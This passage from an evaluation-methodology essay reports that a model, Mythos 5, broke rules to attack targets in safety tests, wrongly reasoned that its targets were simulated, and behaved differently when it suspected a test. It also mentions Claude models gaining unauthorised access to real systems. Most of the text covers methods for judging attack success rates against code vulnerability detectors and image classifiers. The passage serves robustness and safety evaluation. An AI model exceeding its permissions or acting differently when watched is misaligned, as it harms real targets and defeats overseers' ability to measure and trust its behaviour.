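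Because of the fault, seven out of 10 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would break such a rule on a task it could solve. The fault doesn't make the attacks acceptable, since the model could have reported that the task was impossible within the rules. The seven runs are valid evidence of what the model does when the rules block every solution, which also happens in ordinary work.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed the target was real

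According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI could not tell at first how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated copies of the original exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

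The model's answers to direct questions show that it could recognise the harm, but they don't settle what it believed during an attack. A direct question draws attention to the harm, and the model may have given it little weight while working on the task. Either way, an operator couldn't rely on the model's ability to recognise harm to prevent an attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right when the model has no good reason to believe it is in one, because it could wrongly reach the same conclusion in real use.

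Telling a model that a scene is simulated changes what its behaviour shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents are better evidence that a model may keep following a false description of its surroundings than that it would knowingly attack a real target.

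The incidents also show that evaluators can be wrong about whether their own scenarios are simulated. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because it left out some runs that turned out to have internet access. A second search covered about 481 million and found no further cases of similar severity. Checking the network connection before a test begins is safer than relying on the description in the prompt.

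### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test can reverse the result. In an invented example, two models each have 100 runs and mention a test in 40 of them. Model A uses the possibility of a test as an excuse to attack, as Mythos 5 often seemed to do, while Model B behaves well when it suspects a test.

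| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the 40 runs that mention a test | 30 | 0 |
| Attacks in the other 60 runs | 10 | 20 |
| Attack rate over all runs | 40% | 20% |
| Attack rate after discarding runs that mention a test | 17% | 33% |

Discarding those runs excludes three-quarters of Model A's attacks and makes Model B look more dangerous than A, but keeping them counts good behaviour by Model B that may disappear in real use. Publishing both rates is better than choosing one. Even the rate without those runs is not a clean measure of behaviour in real use, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and an opportunity to attack may be what makes it suspicious.

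An evaluator can learn more by varying the scenario than by sorting the results. One version might have obviously invented names and an empty email history, while another has realistic names and emails. The evaluator then assigns each run to a version at random. If the model attacks equally often in both, its behaviour probably doesn't depend much on those clues. If it attacks more often in the realistic version, the artificial version made the model look safer than it is.

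To check that the second version is more realistic, the evaluator can mix its transcripts with records of genuine work and ask people, or a language model that is not under test, to pick out the staged ones. Even if they do no better than guessing, the model under test may notice something they missed, so this check cannot replace the comparison of attack rates.

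## Experiments that separate model weakness from unfamiliar input

Comparing two versions of a scenario shows which clues a model reacts to, and the same approach works for code. Suppose a vulnerability detector is wrong about 5% of ordinary functions, but its error rate rises to 50% when an attack searches for new variable names. Every renamed function compiles and behaves as before, so the examples are valid, but they are full of names like `vrrk` and `oolp`. Any strange names may have confused the detector, or the search may have found particular names that exploit a more specific weakness.

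### Random renaming as a control

To find out, the evaluator can rename the variables without running the attack's search. A program draws names at random from the attack's list, changes as many variables as the attack did, and applies the same validity checks. Suppose the detector is then wrong about 30% of the functions.

| Version of the functions | Error rate | Added errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5% | |
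| Renamed at random | 30% | 25 points |
| Renamed by search | 50% | 20 points more |

As a first estimate, unfamiliar names account for 25 of the 45 percentage points added to the error rate, and the search accounts for the other 20. If random renaming had raised the error rate only to 6%, unfamiliarity would have explained very little of the increase. If random renaming had raised it to 49%, the search would have added almost nothing.

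The split is approximate, mainly because the search gets many tries and the random renaming gets one. The 30% failure rate could arise because 30% of the functions fail under almost any new names and the rest never fail, or because every function fails under 30% of random renamings. In the second case, two independent random tries would make 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the functions fail at least once, slightly more than the search achieved. The evaluator should therefore also give random renaming as many tries as the search had, and count a function as a failure if any try fails. If that gives 45%, then 15 of the search's 20 extra points come from repeated tries and 5 from choosing names cleverly.

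The search may also pick stranger names than a random draw usually gives, so part of its 20 points may be due to unfamiliarity. Part of the 25 points may instead come from lost clues, because names like `length` and `user_input` help a reader find a fault and any random renaming removes them. A second control can use ordinary names from other programs, as Spiess and colleagues did, to remove the clues while keeping the names familiar. Faulty renaming could also add errors, since Hort and colleagues found faults in most of the published transformations they checked.

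Renaming can also correct a detector's errors, which matters most for weak detectors. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six detectors built on older language models. Renaming a function or its parameters without a search lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. ALERT's searched renaming succeeded on 53.62% of functions against a similar CodeBERT detector, but the search may not explain the whole difference. A detector that is right 65% of the time could lose a fifth of its right answers and correct 35% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point. An attack success rate measures only the lost right answers, so the control should measure those losses too.

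### Whether people can still find the answer

An evaluator can also test programmers on the same functions, showing one group the originals and another the renamed versions, and compare the drop in their accuracy with the model's. If people also do much worse on the renamed functions, the renaming probably removed information that anyone would need. If they do just as well, the renamed functions still contain enough information to find the answer, so the model's errors are harder to attribute to missing information. Unfamiliarity may still cause those errors, because people may cope better with strange names than the model does.

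Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how such comparisons can go wrong, using the distinction between *competence* (what a system knows) and *performance* (what it does on a given occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

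A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, and adapting the task to each where necessary. If the detector has to choose between "vulnerable" and "safe" after reading a single function, the programmers should get the same two options and see only that function. If the programmers can take notes or run the code, a language model should be able to as well. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction between performance and competence to language models.

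Evaluators can also easily overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. The students who predicted programs' outputs were right only about 40% of the time even with the original names, and people misclassify some CIFAR-10 photographs before any attack. The evaluator therefore has to measure people's accuracy on the unaltered inputs. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people, unlike models, get tired, so sessions should be short, with altered and unaltered functions in random order.

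A program that analyses code without using the names, or a model with different training data, can replace the programmers if it is accurate on the original functions. If the other model fails on the same renamed functions, that is weak evidence that the functions are unfair, because the two models may share a weakness.

### Failure rates at different levels of perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

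perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8.

The evaluator calculates the perplexity of each altered function, groups the functions by perplexity, and plots the failure rate for each group. A failure rate that rises with perplexity suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to the failures. If the model fails equally often on searched and random renamings of the same perplexity, the search may mostly be finding unusual inputs. If it fails more often on the searched ones, the search exploits something that perplexity doesn't capture.

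An attack keeps a renaming because it made the model fail, so that model fails on 100% of the kept renamings, whatever their perplexity. It is fairer to test both sets on a second copy of the model, trained from a different random start. Long functions can also distort the comparison, because one absurd name barely changes the average over hundreds of tokens. They may also be harder to judge even before renaming, so the evaluator should measure how much renaming raised each function's perplexity.

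Risse and Böhme's results show that a function can look ordinary and still be troublesome. They applied these changes without a search:

| Change | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add white space | Under 1 on average |
| Rename the function or its parameters | About 1 or less |
| Remove comments | About 1 or less |
| Reorder the function's parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Add a new function and call it | 1.8 to 18.1 |
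| Add code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |

They measured naturalness by cross entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. Renaming the parameters was the only change that made the code look less natural, but it did little harm. The three most harmful changes left the code looking about as natural as before, or more so.

Their measure predicted each token only from the one before it. A copied comment scores well because it is real code, even if it comes from a function with the opposite label and has nothing to do with the function around it. A larger language model's perplexity would reflect more of these mismatches, but it would still measure how unpredictable the code is to that model, which may differ from how unfamiliar it is to the detector.

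### Strange mixtures of familiar patterns

With images, researchers have measured unfamiliarity more directly. Most possible grids of pixels look like noise. The tiny fraction that could really occur, such as pictures of letters, is called the *data manifold*. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly by randomly shifting, slanting, resizing and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts.

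They then attacked a classifier in two ways. An ordinary attack changed pixels. Among the images the process could produce, the nearest to the result was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image away from that set. A second attack changed only the letter's slant, size, rotation and position, so the process could still have produced the resulting images. This attack also found errors, though with more difficulty.

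More training images lowered both the error rate on ordinary test images and the success rate of the second attack. They had little effect on the pixel attack's success rate unless the training included adversarial examples. In these experiments, an attack's success rate was therefore a good guide to errors on ordinary images only when the attack used possible images.

The method is harder to use on other data because researchers must approximate the manifold. Stutz and colleagues used image generators to approximate it for handwritten characters, clothes and faces, but most of the altered faces were not very realistic. If the generator is poor, the evaluator can mistake an impossible image for a possible one.

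In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found useful information in the changes that pixel attacks make to images. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. When the wrong classes were random, a new classifier trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

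Some of the 63.3% accuracy may come from visible features that the attack altered slightly. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat, so that the visible features predicted the wrong class. The new classifier was still right on 43.7% of test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. They call these patterns *non-robust features* because they predict the class but a small change can reverse them.

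These two results are consistent if an attacked image combines familiar patterns in an unfamiliar way. For example, it might have the shape of a dog and faint patterns that normally appear with cats. A camera could never produce this combination, but the model's mistake still shows that the model relies on patterns an attacker can easily change.

Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of features people use too, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful at all, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. These patterns also don't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher made adversarial examples without using them, and *Adversarial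 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls blind spots in one particular set of model weights "adversarial bugs".

An evaluator can look for such blind spots by retraining the model from a different random initialization and testing the new model on the examples that fooled the original. Examples that fool both models probably exploit something in the training data or the model's design. Examples that fool only the original may reveal blind spots, but they may also be slightly too weak to fool the new model because the attack stopped as soon as the original's answer changed.

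### Changes that real programmers made

Evaluators can avoid unfamiliar input by using examples that nobody altered for the test. For code, they can search a project's history for refactorings, in which programmers renamed or reorganised code without meaning to change what it does, and run the model on the versions before and after. If the model's answers rarely change, but often change after artificial rewrites of the same size, the artificial rewrites are probably unusual in some way that affects the model. If its answers change about equally often in both cases, unfamiliar input is a poor explanation for the changes.

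Programmers often fix bugs while tidying code, so the evaluator has to check that the code behaves the same before and after the change. Tidying also tends to make code clearer, which may make the later version easier to judge. A well-known project's code may be in the model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory.

Risse and Böhme tested something similar, using repairs instead of refactorings. They collected 13,100 vulnerable C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu, and the programmers' own repaired versions. The six detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on a standard test set but only 43.4% on these pairs. A detector that always gave both versions the same answer would score 50%, because it would get exactly one of each pair right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have got both versions wrong in at least 41% of the pairs.

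The failure is unlikely to come from unfamiliar code, since programmers wrote both versions for the same projects. Training on similar pairs raised the average to only 59.8%, so a lack of training on repairs explains just part of the failure.

Wrong labels may explain some of the rest. Risse and Böhme examined 100 functions labeled vulnerable in the dataset, Devign. They found no vulnerability in 23 of them and could not decide about another nine. If neither version in a pair is vulnerable, a detector that correctly classifies both as safe is marked wrong on the one labeled vulnerable.

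### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

If unfamiliarity causes the errors, training the model on the change should remove them. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on code altered in one way, then tests it on the same kind of change and on a different kind. If the copy improves on both, it has probably learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general. If it improves only on the first, it has only adapted to that kind of change. If it improves on neither, unfamiliarity is probably not the main cause, or the change has removed something the model needs.

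Risse and Böhme did this with 11 kinds of change. The table shows the average result for the six detectors on Devign, compared with ordinary training and testing.

| Training code | Test code | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Altered | −2.5 |
| Altered | Altered in the same way | −0.7 |
| Altered | Altered in a different way | −3.2 |

A second dataset showed the same pattern. The detectors had adapted to particular changes without learning that changes of that kind don't matter. Published defences can therefore look much more robust if the model is trained and tested on the same attack.

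The paper describes the last result as a further 30.2% decrease, but on Devign that is only about 0.7 percentage points. The decrease may not mean that the models became more sensitive to new changes, because they had trained only on altered code, which may have made them slightly worse on ordinary code. Training on a random mixture of changes that excluded the tested one recovered part of the loss, but some changes in the mixture resembled the excluded one.

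Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether training on unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic attacks. Such training would save a lot of time, because the realistic attacks in their study took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack, in per cent.

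| Task | No protection | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Network traffic from hijacked computers | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

For network traffic, the unrealistic examples broke rules that real traffic must follow. But the realistic and unrealistic attacks both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training the model against one protected it against the other. For malware, the unrealistic attacks made much smaller changes than the realistic ones, and in different directions, and training on four times as many examples didn't help. An impossible input can therefore reveal a real weakness if a realistic attack would change the same features.

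The malware result has a possible flaw. One of the unrealistic attacks needs gradients, which the detector, a random forest, doesn't provide. The researchers made that attack's examples by attacking a neural network instead, which may have made them poor training material. But training on examples from another unrealistic attack, which doesn't need gradients, didn't help either.

The text results are harder to interpret because of how Dyrmishi and colleagues define "realistic". For training, they used TextFooler as the realistic attack, reasoning that synonym replacement preserves meaning and grammar, but Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler's replacements often do not. The attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues treated as unrealistic introduced misspellings, which a spelling checker can catch but people can often read. The results may show that learning to withstand misspellings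 gives only limited protection against word replacement, whichever attack is more realistic.

### Whether unfamiliarity excuses the error

If the claim is that a detector resists attackers, then failing to cope with strange names is a weakness, whatever the cause. All the added errors on valid examples count against that claim, including the 25 points from random renaming.

Knowing the cause still helps the developer choose a repair. If random names cause most of the errors, replacing all names with standard ones before running the detector may fix them. If the errors appear only after a search, the developer probably needs to train the detector on examples found by the search and then test it with a different attack.

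The objection is weaker when the input is outside the model's intended use, such as COBOL code given to a detector built for Java. Even then, the model's confidence matters. A detector that labels such a function safe with 51% confidence gives its user some warning, unlike one that does so with 99% confidence. The evaluator should therefore record the model's confidence along with its answers.

### Whether a detector of unfamiliar inputs can decide

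An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how familiar each input looks. Such a detector might seem able to sort an attack's successes into familiar inputs, which reveal a weakness, and unfamiliar ones, which don't.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on attacked images and found all of them inadequate. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random unaltered image as more familiar than a random attacked one. Guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet photographs altered by projected gradient descent, 12 of the 16 detectors scored below 6% with one common classifier, which means they almost always rated the attacked image as more familiar.

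This probably happens because many of these detectors use the classifier's own confidence or internal features, so an attack that makes the classifier very sure of a wrong answer also makes the image look familiar to the detector. A score near 0% still separates the two groups, so the evaluator could reverse the detector's verdict, but an attacker could then aim for a more ordinary level of confidence.

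The best detector against this attack, MDS, scored 99.95%, but it scored only 49.18% against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors. Lorenz and colleagues note that an attacker who targets detectors directly can easily evade many of them with slight changes.

As with a naturalness check, the evaluator should attack the detector along with the model. If small changes can flip the detector's output as easily as the model's, the detector cannot reliably separate successful attacks that used unusual inputs from those that did not. Even a detector that could not be fooled would show only that an input is unusual. To learn whether the unusual part caused the error, the evaluator has to change that part and leave the rest of the input alone.

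## Turning a raw success rate into a defensible figure

An evaluator who has settled the claim and the constraints can produce the figure itself in six steps:

1. Write down the claim and the constraints before running the attack.
2. Put every constraint that a program can check inside the attack's search.
3. Confirm that the attack can find a weakness planted in the model on purpose.
4. Run the attack and save every success.
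5. Have people judge a random sample of the successes.
6. Correct the raw rate for invalid examples and for the reviewers' own mistakes, and give a range.

Someone auditing a published figure can start at step 5 if the researchers released their successful examples.

### A worked audit

Suppose a vulnerability detector is right about 900 functions, and an attack makes it change its answer on 630 of them. The raw attack success rate is 70%. Reviewers draw 200 of the 630 at random and accept 120 as valid. The valid share is 60%, so:

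valid attack success rate = 70% × 60% = 42%

Another random sample of 200 would have given a slightly different valid share. The standard error of the share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, from 53% to 67%, and multiplying by the raw rate gives a corrected success rate of 37% to 47%.

This calculation treats the 70% as exact and ignores that the reviewers saw nearly a third of all the successes. The effects of these two shortcuts roughly cancel if the claim is about similar functions in general. If the claim is only about these 900 functions, the interval narrows to about 38% to 46%.

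The sample has to be random. The first 200 successes in the log may come from short functions, which an attack can finish quickly and which may be easier to alter safely.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers sometimes reject valid examples and accept invalid ones. If v is the true valid share, b the share of valid examples they accept and a the share of invalid examples they accept, then the share they accept overall is b × v + a × (1 − v). Solving for v gives:

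v = (accepted share − a) / (b − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which comes from medical screening, to language models that grade answers. The formula works equally well for human reviewers.

To estimate b, the evaluator can mix unaltered functions into the reviewers' pile without telling them which is which. If the dataset's labels are right, these functions are all valid, so every rejection is a mistake. Estimating a requires adding functions made invalid on purpose, for example by changing `<` to `<=`. The table shows how different error rates would change the audit's result.

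| Valid examples accepted | Invalid examples accepted | Corrected valid share | Valid attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 42.0% |
| 95% | 0% | 63.2% | 44.2% |
| 95% | 10% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| 95% | 20% | 53.3% | 37.3% |

The two kinds of mistake bias the result in opposite directions, so correcting for only one can make the estimate worse. The error rates are also estimates. If those in the third row came from 100 unaltered and 100 deliberately invalid functions, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 35% to 48%.

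Reviewers may also find altered functions harder to judge than unaltered ones. If gibberish names made them accept only 85% of valid examples while they still accepted 10% of invalid ones, the corrected rate would be 46.7%. The evaluator can measure this effect by adding functions that have randomly chosen names and have passed the compiler, a scope check and the project's tests.

### What a clean sample of 20 rules out

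Finding no faults in 20 cases shows only, at 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 14%. If a share r of all cases is faulty, the chance of drawing 20 good ones is (1 − r)²⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 13.9%. The 20-function check by Hort and colleagues supports no stronger claim about the code transformations that passed it. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a fault.

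The reviewers should sample the attack's successes even if someone has already checked the rewriting tool. Invalid examples can be far more common among the successes than among all the alterations, as they were for Detector A in the opening section.

### Why filtering gives only a lower bound

An attacker who knew the rules could run the same attack and keep only the valid results, so 42% is a lower bound on their success rate, apart from sampling and reviewer error. They could probably do better, because about 252 of the 630 successes in the audit were invalid, and the attack stopped on each of those functions as soon as the detector's output changed. If a longer search found a valid alteration for half of them, the rate would rise from 42% to 56%.

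The gap can be much larger. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) attacked two neural networks, one that looks for traffic from hijacked computers and one that screens loan applications. An altered row was valid only if it obeyed certain rules, for instance that a loan's monthly instalment must follow from its amount, interest rate and length. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each attack fooled the model, with and without counting rows that broke the rules.

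| Attack | Traffic, all | Traffic, valid | Loans, all | Loans, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ignoring the rules | 100 | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| The same, with rows repaired afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent with a penalty for breaking rules | 17.57 | 0 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Genetic search that includes the rules | 100 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |

A rule-following attack fooled both models almost every time, but an evaluator who ran the ordinary attack and filtered its results would have concluded that nobody could fool either one.

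The genetic search starts from copies of the original row, which obeys every rule. It then tries to simultaneously lower the model's score for the original class, the size of the change, and the amount by which the row breaks the rules. Some of its advantage comes from being a different kind of search, so comparing the two gradient attacks better isolates the effect of the rules. In that comparison, the gain was modest on loans and zero on traffic, where 360 rules pushed the search in conflicting directions. Constraints should therefore be part of the search, provided the search method can handle them.

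Researchers have disagreed about how much a domain's rules protect a model. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) found that up to 82% of adversarial examples broke the rules of their domain, and concluded that the rules make valid ones far harder to find. But *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports success rates above 95% for attacks designed to obey the rules, and about 50% even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features. *CaFA* also supports the view that the rules offer limited protection. On a phishing detector, a tuned version of projected gradient descent had a valid success rate of 3.3% without access to the rules and 67.1% with access.

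The 67.1% figure depends on the accuracy of the rules, which an algorithm learned from data. When the researchers deliberately broke known rules in a banking dataset, a rule set learned in the same way caught only 7.9% of the broken rows. A stricter set caught 75.1% but rejected about 12% of genuine rows. An automatic check, like a human reviewer, therefore accepts some invalid examples and rejects some valid ones.

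New search methods also need testing under the same constraints as old ones. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers often change the permitted alterations along with the search, which makes it impossible to tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search or looser constraints. TextFooler's apparent lead over GeneticAttack, for example, came from looser constraints. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) held the constraints fixed and found that more elaborate optimisation did not improve on existing text attacks, while simple heuristics did well with about a tenth of the queries. The paper suggests that the constraints in that benchmark are too strict to reveal differences between searches, so a comparison under equal constraints is fair but may not be informative.

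### Attacks too weak to find what is there

Reviewing an attack's successes cannot reveal the valid examples it missed. An evaluation can both miss valid examples and count invalid ones, so a plausible success rate is not evidence that the evaluation is free of these errors.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by giving it a model with a weakness they planted. Most image classifiers first turn an image into a list of features, and a final layer turns the features into an answer. For each test image, the researchers keep the first part and train a new final layer:

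1. They make random copies of the image with changes well inside the permitted limit, and others with changes exactly at the limit.
2. They train the new layer to give one answer for the original and the inner copies, and a different answer for the copies at the limit.
3. They run the original attack on the modified model.

Every copy at the perturbation limit is now an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one of them or a similar one. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test.

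One of the 11 defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified models. Part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every modified model, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the attack in its original evaluation ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

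Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from its own answer instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not expose this because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The evaluator should therefore also run random guessing, and make the test harder if guessing does nearly as well as the attack. Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough.

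The same idea should work for code. The evaluator could retrain a detector's final layer to give the wrong answer on a few renamings that pass every validity check, then see if the attack finds any of them.

If an attack fails the test, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to find out why. It lists six warning signs for gradient-based attacks, each with a remedy.

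| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Replace the part of the model that blocks it with an approximation |
| Tiny changes to the input make the model's loss jump around | Average over many slightly different inputs |
| The search found an adversarial example but returned a later, failed attempt | Return the best result instead of the last |
| The attack was still making progress when it stopped | Allow more steps or larger ones |
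| The examples fool a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete system |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the quantity that the search optimises |

The evaluator should check the first two on a handful of inputs before running the full attack. The third can affect any search, and Pintor and colleagues found it in four widely used attack libraries. The last is easy to apply to code or text. If an attack is allowed to rewrite the whole function and still cannot change a detector's answer, the attack almost certainly has a fault.

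Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven published defences, using 100 test inputs for each. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and at most 9% under the repaired ones. Their control, a model trained on adversarial examples, showed no warning signs, and its robust accuracy stayed at 48%. It had looked worse than most of the others but was the only one with much robustness, although the models were not all trained on the same images. Pintor and colleagues warn that an attack with no warning signs may still be weaker than one nobody has tried.

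Even a good attack can fail because of its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks with equal computing budgets and scores each by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts. The paper advises evaluators to inspect an attack's code before relying on it.

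### Comparing models and attacks

Correcting for invalid examples can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two detectors in the opening section, but a small sample may leave the new order uncertain. Suppose a second detector has a raw rate of 60% on the same 900 functions as the detector in the audit, and reviewers accept 170 of 200 sampled successes. The second detector looks more robust because its raw rate is lower, but its valid rate is 51%, compared with 42% for the audited detector. With 200 reviewed examples for each detector, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 15 points, so the audited detector is probably more robust. With only 50 for each, the interval would include zero, so the order would be uncertain.

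The effect of constraints also differs between attacks. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), rules for valid network traffic reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. In *CaFA*, a genetic search beat CaFA's own attack against one type of model on two of the three datasets when the attacks had no access to the constraints, but CaFA's attack did better when they had access.

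The methods being compared also need the same number of attempts. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two ways to make a chat assistant break its rules and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise this comparison because the first method had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. A method that works on only 1% of attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

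Mistakes in judging success can distort a comparison even if the judge is equally accurate for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Against the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the real successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes. Against the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. They also cite published results in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A judge based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

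Correcting for reviewers' mistakes can make such a comparison worse if the evaluator uses the same error rates for both sides. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other, and neither 95% interval included zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, so error rates measured on one model did not fit the other.

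Separate corrections with the same formula gave intervals too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies more on human marking of each model's own answers, got the direction right but overestimated the gap, putting it at 13 to 15 points. An audit that compares two models or attacks should therefore measure the reviewers' error rates separately for each. If the reviewers accept invalid examples almost as often as valid ones, b − a is close to zero and the formula magnifies small errors. In that case, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

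### What to report

A short statement can give readers what they need to judge the figure. For the audit above, with some details invented, it might read:

- **Claim:** someone who can rewrite vulnerable or safe functions can make this detector give the wrong answer.
- **Constraints:** the function must compile and keep its original label, and its names may be anything. The search enforced only the compiler check.
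- **Checks:** the attack found planted examples in 97% of modified detectors, compared with 20% for random guessing.
- **Sample:** 200 of the 630 successes, drawn at random and mixed with 100 unaltered and 100 deliberately invalid functions.
- **Agreement:** two people judged each function separately and agreed on 91%, and a third settled the rest. Together they accepted 95% of the unaltered functions and 10% of the invalid ones.
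- **Rates:** 70% raw and 41% valid after correction, with a 95% interval of 35% to 48%. The valid rate is a lower bound because the search did not check labels.
- **Released examples:** all 630 successes with their originals, the 200 verdicts and the attack's code and settings.
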